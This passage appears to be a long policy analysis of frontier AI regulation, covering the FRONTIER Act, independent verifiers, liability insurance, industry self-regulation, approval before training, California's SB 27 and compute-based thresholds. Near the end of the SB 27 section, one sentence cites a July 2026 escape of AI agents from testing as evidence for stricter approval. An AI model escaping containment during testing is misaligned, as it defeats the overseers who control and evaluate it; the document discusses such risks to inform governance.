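The government itself would handle imminent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed one, and an IVO that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask the secretary for a hearing, but could go to court only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. ARI's plan would involve a court much sooner.

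No federal official, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House may have used export controls for that reason with Anthropic's Fable model. It could no longer do so, though it could still impose them by citing a different reason.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. That covers most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws, and their attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules.

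The FRONTIER Act's override of state law has no end date, unlike the three-year block in the Great American AI Act draft. It also has no delayed start, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, so some state duties could end before the federal ones began.

The bill has not become law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass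 it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### California's failed bill and Connecticut's pilot

States have mostly considered voluntary versions. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when the private governance paper appeared, turned the idea into model legislation. In Fathom's published outline, a state sets outcomes based on public feedback, and licensed IVOs write technical criteria and check whether companies meet them.

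California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut enacted a more cautious version that spring. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations in a multiyear pilot, and certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't make it immune. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

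Connecticut's pilot may show whether credible IVOs come forward and whether a partial legal benefit is enough to attract companies. It is unlikely to show whether IVOs prevent catastrophes, because a few years without one would be weak evidence that they do.

Fathom no longer treats a voluntary market as the answer to every risk. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it supports compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for harms to people and property, and it acknowledges that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better. This concession is important because Hadfield and Clark relied on competition to make private regulators better and cheaper than public ones.

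### Mandatory insurance as an alternative

The chief objection to IVOs is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that judge them. An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this gives IVOs a financial incentive that may conflict with high standards. Having few customers makes the problem worse. If an IVO has two clients that each pay $10 million a year, offending one of them could cost it half its income. It risks losing a client whenever a contract comes up for renewal, while the government may never revoke its licence.

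The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer also depends on developers' payments, but it loses its own money if it underestimates the danger. Suppose an insurer provides $500 million of cover, and the chance of a catastrophe that would use up the full amount rises from 1% to 2% a year. An IVO's fee would stay the same, but the insurer's expected loss would rise by $5 million a year, giving it reason to charge more, demand better safeguards or refuse cover.

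In comments on California's frontier AI report, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) similarly argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which often know the cheapest effective ones. An insurer with many clients can also profit from precautions that no single client would pay for. A blog post from the Institute gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from that wider protection, while the homeowner does not.

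Insurers may not be able to play this role for AI yet. They cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could not verify customers' precautions. Thomas adds that insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. The entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, half the property damage that would make an AI incident catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act.

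To cover larger losses, Trout (2024) proposes that the government run a compulsory disaster insurance programme for developers of models above a computing threshold, with prices that reflect each developer's risk. To estimate those risks, officials would need expertise that governments lack. Trout also recognises that the financial argument fails for threats to human existence, because governments could not pay for those either.

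Insurance and private verification could work together. Insurers need inspectors, and an independent verification organization (IVO) hired by an insurer would have a client that wants to know about any problems it finds.

### Changing who hires the verifier

Other reformers would keep IVOs but take the hiring decision away from developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the top companies would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Anthropic suggests ratings and random assignment for the same purpose, and ARI suggests a fund for developers' fees. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, offers some support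 for random assignment and central payment.

These remedies make verifiers more independent by weakening the market between them and developers. If developers cannot choose their verifiers, verifiers no longer need to compete for clients on price or efficiency. An agency could restore some competition by using ratings to give more work to the best verifiers. But officials would have to be able to judge the quality of that work, so this arrangement needs more expertise in government than one in which developers choose.

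### Industry bodies under public supervision

Developers could also write binding rules together, under a public agency that can overrule them. Thomas models this on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms. These firms must join it to trade, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews major rule changes before they take effect. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days.

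For AI, Thomas would build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that included every major frontier developer except xAI in April 2026. Congress would make membership compulsory and create an agency with final authority over the forum's rules and penalties. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The forum could suspend a model that a member had released without the required tests. Since the same rules would bind every competitor, no developer would fall behind by spending more on safety. A voluntary scheme like Ball's cannot guarantee this, because a developer can stay out.

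The electricity grid is another precedent. After blackouts across the north-eastern United States in 2003, Congress gave an industry association the job of writing and enforcing reliability standards. A federal commission approves the standards and can request new ones. In a 2024 article for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, Christopher Covino proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Covino thought developers might accept it as a lesser evil than direct regulation, but expected valid concerns about self-policing and lax standards.

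Industry influence could be harder to control in AI than in finance. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical securities firm. Thomas's proposed safeguards are independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. That agency would also need enough expertise to reject a weak rule before anything went wrong, because a weak rule on biological weapons might look adequate for years, whereas a blackout may expose one for the electricity grid.

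## The case against dividing oversight by stakes

Examiners, licensed verifiers and insurers would all concentrate on a handful of frontier developers. Two groups of critics think this is a mistake, for opposite reasons. One points out that systems outside direct review already harm large numbers of people. The other wants to slow AI development down, or to stop developers from building the most dangerous models until someone else agrees they can do so safely.

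### Small harms in large numbers

Suppose employers use one hiring tool to screen 20 million applications a year, and it wrongly rejects 0.5% of them, or 100,000, because of the applicant's age. If one in ten of those applicants would otherwise have got the job, and each loses $10,000 in pay, the loss is $100 million a year. Ten such tools would cost applicants $1 billion, which matches the property damage threshold for a catastrophic AI incident under California's SB 53. But the law would not apply, because lost pay is not property damage and the loss comes from many separate decisions.

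The errors would also be hard to spot. An inspector who checked 100 of the tool's decisions at random would have a 61% chance of picking no wrongful rejections (0.995¹⁰⁰). Even if the inspector picked one, it might look like any other rejection. The pattern becomes clear only when someone compares results by age across thousands of applications.

A hiring tool can add harm even if it discriminates no more than human recruiters do. Recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one turns down may do well with the next. When many employers share a tool, it can reject the same applicant at every one.

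Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after applying for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform without success. In May 2025, a federal court in California let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue. The court did not decide whether the software discriminates.

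Lending raises similar problems. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by scoring them on the average loan default rate at their college. Children can also be harmed. In January 2026, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, agreed to settle lawsuits from families who blamed it for harm to their children, including the suicide of a 14-year-old.

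Fraud and wrong official information can spread just as widely. Senator Josh Becker warns in *Senator Becker Introduces Digital Dignity Act to Protect Californians* that criminals increasingly use realistic AI-generated images, audio and video to commit fraud. In 2024, reporters at The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot for businesses wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

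Rules for powerful models do little about most of this. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, praised the preventive approach of a proposed California law. But she added in ABC News' *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California* that many current risks remained unaddressed, including biased algorithms that set workers' pay or control access to healthcare.

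### What happens when regulators look away

Other regulators have faced this problem for decades. In their 2012 work, Black and Baldwin drew on research with the four environmental regulators of the UK and Ireland and found several ways in which neglecting low-risk activities can go wrong.

Low risks do not always stay low. A factory may switch to more dangerous chemicals, or its managers may grow careless once inspectors visit less often. A software company can change a hiring tool much faster than a factory can change its production line, so an old risk score may soon be useless.

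The way a regulator groups risks can also hide them. A regulator that scores each farm separately may miss the combined damage the farms do to a river. One that scores each employer separately may count a single large risk, the tool they all use, as thousands of small ones.

Regulators that stop inspecting often rely on complaints, which work when people can see the damage, such as a river turning purple. Complaints are nearly useless for detecting pollution that seeps in from many places at once, and they may be equally poor at revealing biased software. A rejected applicant seldom knows that a program made the decision, let alone how it treated other applicants.

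Ranking risks by stakes is partly political. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, argue that choosing which risks to put first unavoidably involves value judgements. They had noted earlier that an agency may label only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to manage. An AI regulator with 20 examiners might therefore limit its high-stakes tier to what those examiners can supervise, however dangerous the systems outside it are.

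Black and Baldwin list 22 tools that regulators can use for low risks, rather than recommending that they inspect everything. Many of these tools cost less than routine visits. The table shows some of them and how a regulator might adapt them to hiring software.

| Method | Environmental example | Possible use for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Operators tell the regulator where they are | Vendors list their tools and the employers using them |
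| Indirect measurement | Officials sample a river instead of visiting every farm | Officials compare interview rates by age across many employers |
| Random checks | Officials inspect a few sites and publicise the policy | Officials send a few employers test applications that differ only in age |
| Shared inspections | Companies that check farms for supermarkets send their findings to the regulator | Auditors whom large employers already hire send their findings to the regulator |
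| Better design | Manufacturers improve septic tanks | The vendor corrects a fault once for all its customers |

These methods can save a lot of work. The Environment Agency in England and Wales cut its inspections of pig and poultry farms in the shared scheme from two a year to one every three years, while private companies inspected the farms annually. In several US states, a programme that combined self-certification with targeted and random inspections improved compliance. Self-certification works well for firms that want to comply and know how, but badly for others.

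Black and Baldwin's framework therefore considers both the type of risk and the type of firm. They tested it on septic tanks, of which Ireland alone had more than 300,000. At a workshop, regulators judged that most owners had little interest in maintaining their tanks and little idea how. The regulators ruled out routine inspections as too expensive and favoured sampling water to find problem areas, making occasional random checks, requiring owners to certify their own tanks, running information campaigns and getting industry to improve the tanks' design. Small employers that buy hiring software resemble these owners, because few could test the software themselves.

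British agencies applied the framework to small sewage discharges, and Scotland's also used it for petrol stations and dry cleaners, according to LSE's *Making waste treatment safer business*. This shows that officials found it usable, but not that it reduced pollution. Black and Baldwin cite evidence that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little difference. A regulator may therefore lose little by visiting less often, as long as it has another way to detect problems.

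### How far existing law protects people

Supporters of dividing oversight by stakes reply that the law still applies to the lower tier. Employment agencies, consumer protection offices and courts can deal with a biased hiring tool, and they know more about employment than an AI regulator would. The Workday and Earnest cases both relied on laws that apply to people and software alike. States are also adding specific protections. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 947, which would bar employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers (Senator Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

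These protections are slow and mostly work after the harm has happened. Mobley first sued in 2023, and two years later the court was still deciding who could join the case. Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, which is discrimination that appears in unequal results, whether or not it was intended. Biased software often discriminates this way, so state enforcement has become more important.

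Congress could weaken the states too, depending on how it words a federal override. Neither the draft Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act would stop Massachusetts from suing a lender like Earnest, because both target state rules for AI developers. A broader override could remove laws written for AI in hiring or lending, such as SB 947, while leaving general discrimination law in place. Senator Josh Becker's *Becker helps lead the way for AI controls* notes that a December 2025 executive order had already tried to limit state regulation of AI. The order named and criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but it cannot repeal a state law.

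Existing law therefore answers part of the objection. It gives people a remedy when they know that a system harmed them and can wait for it, but it does much less about harm that no single victim can see. This gap is a good argument against exempting the lower tier from oversight altogether, but a weaker one against delegation, because a regulator could leave the testing to firms and still collect their results and make random checks.

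These critics would have to reconsider if data from many ordinary AI systems showed that the systems made fewer errors than the people they replaced, and that no group fared much worse. They would also be wrong if existing agencies regularly found and corrected biased systems before anyone complained. Nobody can settle either point without data from some of the cheap monitoring that Black and Baldwin describe.

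### Approval before training

Some critics want more control over frontier models than supervision would give. One option is approval regulation, under which a company cannot sell, or in some cases develop, a product until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe.

American drug law moved towards this after a disaster in 1937. A company tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

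*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI, based mainly on how the FAA certifies new aircraft designs. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The process would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its training schedule, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also forecasts what the model will be able to do at set points during training. It cannot start until a federal agency approves.
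2. During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against its forecasts. The agency lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency verifies the results.
4. If the model passes, the agency specifies how the developer may use or release it and which safety measures must continue.

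The agency gets involved before training because once a model is finished, a foreign government could steal it or the developer could start using it internally without permission.

The forecasts are meant to show how well a developer understands its own model. If a developer predicts that a half-trained model will solve 20% to 30% of a set of hacking problems, and the model solves 55%, the agency could pause training until the developer adds stronger safeguards. The developer therefore risks a delay if it forecasts too low, and has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need if it forecasts too high.

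Approval regulation still divides systems by stakes, and developers still run most of the tests. But developers can no longer decide for themselves when to start training or release a model. Wills's supervisors would have less control at the start, because a developer would have to accept supervision before training but would not need approval for each model.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that proving safety would be very difficult. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits expected casualties to one per 10,000 launches. Nobody has the data to calculate a similar figure for a frontier model. An AI regulator would also need a list of everything that could go wrong, and could easily miss a new kind of danger or several safeguards failing together.

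Requiring approval would amount to a ban if the agency demanded proof that nobody could supply, but certifying models on weak evidence could create false confidence. The paper suggests a compromise: developers would reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and keep it below a clearly unacceptable level. Officials would not need precise estimates, but they would still have to make the same kind of judgement that supervision requires. Supporters of approval could answer that developers should not build a model until someone can show it is safe enough.

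### SB 27 and the pace of development

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow developers down even if none of their models had failed a safety test. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, the same day as AB 1. Lawmakers will consider it in the session that begins in earnest on January 4, 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

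The bill aims to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that its main limits would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 1, 2027, these developers would face two restrictions:

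- **A computing cap:** a developer could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A deployment lag:** after last changing a model, a developer would have to wait for a set period before using it to automate frontier research. It could still sell access to customers in the meantime.

The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting period. If the waiting period were six months, a developer that finished a model in January could sell it immediately but could not use it to help build the next one until July.

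A cap on the share of computing power a developer can use for research might slow research less than it appears to. Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research, and the state sets the cap at 40%. Research falls to 40 units, but if the developer expands to 150 units, it can use 60 for research again. The cap therefore restrains a fast-growing developer only for a while, unless the state keeps lowering it.

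Under a California bill, the state's Office of Emergency Services could, from July 2027, require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety and limit the rate of progress in other ways. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, Newsweek reported. But even this bill would initially rely on developers' own figures, because independent verification would start only in October 2028 and the state would have no power to audit the figures before then.

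Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they see several ways around it. The restrictions do not cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer, and better methods could make such models good enough to do AI research. Start-ups could also use a large developer's newest model for research without any lag, and their discoveries might reach that developer. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could, "quite optimistically", gain about a year.

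Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, despite thinking a year earlier that officials might implement such a law badly or too aggressively, and now accepts that risk because AI systems could begin improving themselves in less than a year. Other proposals go further. The California package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the development of superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

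### Cost, power and foreign competition

The regulator need not be very expensive. The Food and Drug Administration budgeted $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products in 2024, but it oversees about 30,000 of them, far more than the number of models a frontier AI regulator would review. The delay to useful models would be a larger drawback than the expense. *Certified Safe* also recognises that smaller firms might need subsidies to get through the process. SB 27 largely avoids that problem, because few companies spend $1 billion a year on frontier research.

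Opponents also worry about concentrating power. Under approval regulation, officials who favoured one company could keep its rivals from starting to train a model, and a slow process could protect companies whose models already had approval. SB 27 is less open to the second criticism because, as Mowshowitz points out, it would restrict the leading developers but not their smaller rivals. The deployment lag would also give customers access to a new model before its developer could use it to automate frontier research. But the Office of Emergency Services would have considerable discretion over how quickly a major industry could advance.

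Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. If foreign developers were six months behind and kept their pace, a law that delayed American developers by a year would leave the Americans six months behind. Lifland and colleagues want to use the extra time to do safety research and arrange a longer slowdown, nationally and internationally. Without an international agreement, the research might still help, but the most capable models could come from countries where California's rules do not apply. Strong security could preserve some of the American lead by making models harder to steal, which is one reason *Certified Safe* proposes checking data centres before training begins.

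Some of the case for tighter control depends on predictions that events can test. In *Analyzing SB 27*, one author sees even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" by May 2027, and the others put that point later in the year. SB 27 would require developers to survey their employees about how much AI speeds up their work. If those surveys showed only modest gains through 2028, the case for an urgent slowdown would be much weaker. The case for requiring approval before training would weaken if developers' forecasts repeatedly matched what their models could do and tests before release reliably predicted how models behaved afterwards. Failures like the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents during testing are evidence for requiring approval.

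## Whether high-stakes systems can be identified in advance

Supporters and critics of a lower tier both assume that someone can tell which systems belong in it. Laws and proposals sort systems by the computation used to train a model, the size of its developer, the abilities the model shows in tests, and what people use it for. Any of these can work tolerably well when legislators first choose it, but the errors grow as developers find cheaper ways to build capable models and customers find new uses for old products, so it matters a great deal who can correct a classification.

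### The thresholds compared

Training computation is the most common starting point because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is measured in operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and several later instruments use the same number. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

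| Instrument | Training computation | Developer size | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | No minimum | European Commission, which can also designate individual models below the line |
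| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum for basic duties; higher tiers start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, then $5 billion and $10 billion | Under secretary of commerce can raise it; only Congress can lower it |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | More than 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Agency reviews the criteria at least once a year |
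| ARI's blueprint (proposal) | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million in training costs in the past year | Regulator reviews the computation threshold on a fixed cycle |

All the American instruments impose their heaviest duties only on developers that meet both a computation test and a size test, so a developer wrongly excluded by either test escapes those duties.

### How a computation threshold wears out

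A fixed number of operations produces a more capable system each year because developers improve their methods and training data. If a dangerous ability takes *C* operations to produce today, and the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer will need *C*/*r*ᵗ operations after *t* years. If *r* is 3, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

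The true rate is probably higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. Ho put an 80% chance on a yearly fall of between 2 and 50 times. The table applies those rates to an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
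|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Ho's best guess is that the ability would reach even the EU's lower threshold within a year, but Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep secret how much computation they use in training, benchmarks become too easy to show long-run trends, and estimates of progress in the main stage of training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a two- to sixfold yearly improvement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, based partly on subjective weights for different levels of ability. A legislator can't safely rely on any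 one of these estimates, but under almost all of them a threshold fixed for five years would be badly out of date.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using AI to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. It attributed only about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. If only chips became cheaper, a developer would pay less to train a model but would need just as many operations, so the model would stay on the same side of a training-compute threshold.

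Small developers may also benefit less from new methods than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade at the scale of leading models, but perhaps only 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations. The paper extrapolated from tiny experiments across about five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, the developers most likely to slip under a threshold are well-funded companies just behind the leaders, rather than hobbyists.

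### Raising the line or lowering it

The largest training runs keep growing, while the computation needed for a given ability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs grow about fivefold a year and have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. After two years, a regulator would therefore have to raise a 10²⁶ threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁷ to keep watching only the leaders, but lower it to 10²⁴, on Ho's best guess, to keep catching every model with today's dangerous abilities, a difference of a factor of 2,500.

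It is reasonable both to focus on the leading models and to keep supervising older ones that are dangerous. The leading models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models, diverting scarce officials from the most advanced ones. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears.

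Under the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the under secretary of commerce would have to decide at least every two years whether to raise the bill's computation, revenue and spending thresholds, but could not lower them. The thresholds are supposed to capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. Yet greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower a computation threshold, because it lets smaller training runs produce the same dangerous abilities. Even if the under secretary agreed, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. States might be unable to fill the gap, since the bill would also bar many of their own rules on catastrophic risk.

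The restriction can be defended on the grounds that it stops an agency from extending its own reach to start-ups without a vote in Congress. Letting the agency lower the threshold temporarily, with the change lapsing unless Congress confirmed it, would offer much of the same protection without leaving a known danger outside the law for years.

### What training computation leaves out

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more computing time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. A year later, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on improving a smaller model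 after the main stage of training, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On some benchmarks, reasoning models like o1 brought as large a gain as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models.

The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and other substantial modifications as well as for the original training. It does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A customer who let a model work for ten hours instead of ten minutes, or ran a hundred copies together, might get abilities that the developer's tests had missed, without adding to the computation counted under the Act.

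Distillation is even harder to count. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a distilled language model kept 97% of the original's performance and took 3% of the computation to train. If the same ratio held for a 10²⁶-operation model, which is far from certain, the copy would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and fall below every threshold in the table.

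These methods help developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to follow the leaders closely. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training computation. That is one case from early 2025, and a benchmark score can overstate how useful a model is in practice. Even so, a lag of months is short compared with the FRONTIER Act's two-year reviews. Classifying an open-weight model correctly before release also matters more, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

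### Regulating the developer as an entity

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold for regulation on the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research into broadly capable AI. The law would then apply to all the company's activities, including models that no computation threshold would catch.

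Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's failings can make a sound financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because the safety of a widely used model depends on continuous work by its developer, such as blocking new ways to get around its safeguards.

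Some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government could steal a training method and use it to build its own model. An employee could sabotage a developer's security systems. A developer might combine a capable agent that contains no information about biological weapons with a weaker model that does, creating a risk that neither poses alone. Rules that apply only to models above a threshold could miss all of these dangers.

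An entity threshold is also easier to administer. Budgets change more slowly than training methods, and officials can check spending without deciding whether a model's total computation includes failed training runs or the computation used to generate its training data. Developers also have less room to arrange their training to keep each model just under a per-model threshold.

Spending is a better way to identify today's leading developers than the companies that will later build dangerous models by catching up with them. If the computation needed to produce an ability costs $1 billion now and the amount needed falls tenfold a year, it will cost $10 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. A company could then build a model with that ability while spending far less than a $1 billion threshold. Entity-based regulation therefore suits close supervision of the largest developers,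 but someone still has to look for dangerous models elsewhere.

### Measuring capability directly

An alternative is to regulate models that can do dangerous things, however much they cost to build. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a workable definition based on capability, with CAISI's help. Anthropic says adding a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

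Regulators cannot easily use a capability threshold to decide who must test, because nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has tested it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that researchers disagree about which test results should cause alarm. Such a threshold would also discourage developers from testing, as Coglianese and Lazer's model implies. The solution is to require testing above some low, easily measured threshold and use the results to decide which models need closer review.

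EU law already uses both training computation and capabilities to identify models that pose a systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities even if its training computation falls below 10²⁵ operations. However, the AI Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models' (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Read literally, this definition becomes harder to meet as the most advanced models improve, so an older model could cease to meet it while remaining just as able to help an attacker.

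### Sorting by use

Legislators can't learn much about the stakes of a hiring tool from the amount of computation involved, so for such products they usually list the uses they consider high-risk. They have to foresee those uses and describe them narrowly enough to leave ordinary software alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have covered almost any automated choice with a material effect on someone's access to work, credit or other services. They thought a small business might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

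The same software can also move between risk categories. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* gives the example of a tool that plans employees' shifts. The tool might be low-risk under the EU AI Act if it relies on expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it relies on the employees' own characteristics. An employer could make it high-risk by connecting a new data source.

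The EU lets the provider decide some of these cases. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed high-risk areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
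- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that falls within a listed use.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. A program that converts job applications into a standard format would probably qualify, while one that scores applicants' personalities would not. A program that summarises each application for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its maker could call the summary preparatory, but if the program leaves out an applicant's best qualification, the omission may well determine who gets an interview.

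The provider must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and show it to national authorities on request. It does not need approval, but it must enter the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that duty, calling registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but reduced the information providers must enter. Authorities will still have a list of companies that exempted themselves, but because each entry will contain less detail, they may have to request more of the full assessments to find the doubtful ones.

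The Omnibus also narrowed the conditions under which AI in regulated products counts as high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says this should prevent companies from classifying too many products as high-risk. The change also makes the provider's prediction of what would happen if the system failed more important.

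### How consistently firms classify their systems

Providers have had to work without final guidance. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with examples by February 2, 2026. A draft appeared on May 19 and was still not final in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how 78 employees of one large industrial company used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems. The researchers watched the first 11, then let the other 67 work alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned having to know whether other EU laws required an outside assessment of their product. In the observed sessions, several people misclassified a system because they considered how someone might misuse it instead of what it was for. Only half of those who answered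 a later question about confidence felt able to apply the rules on their own using the questionnaire.

The appliedAI Institute examined 628 German start-ups, using a language model and human reviewers to classify 2,451 uses from public descriptions. It could not classify 69 of the companies. It rated 142 of the other 559, or 25.4%, as high-risk. The Institute contrasted this with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

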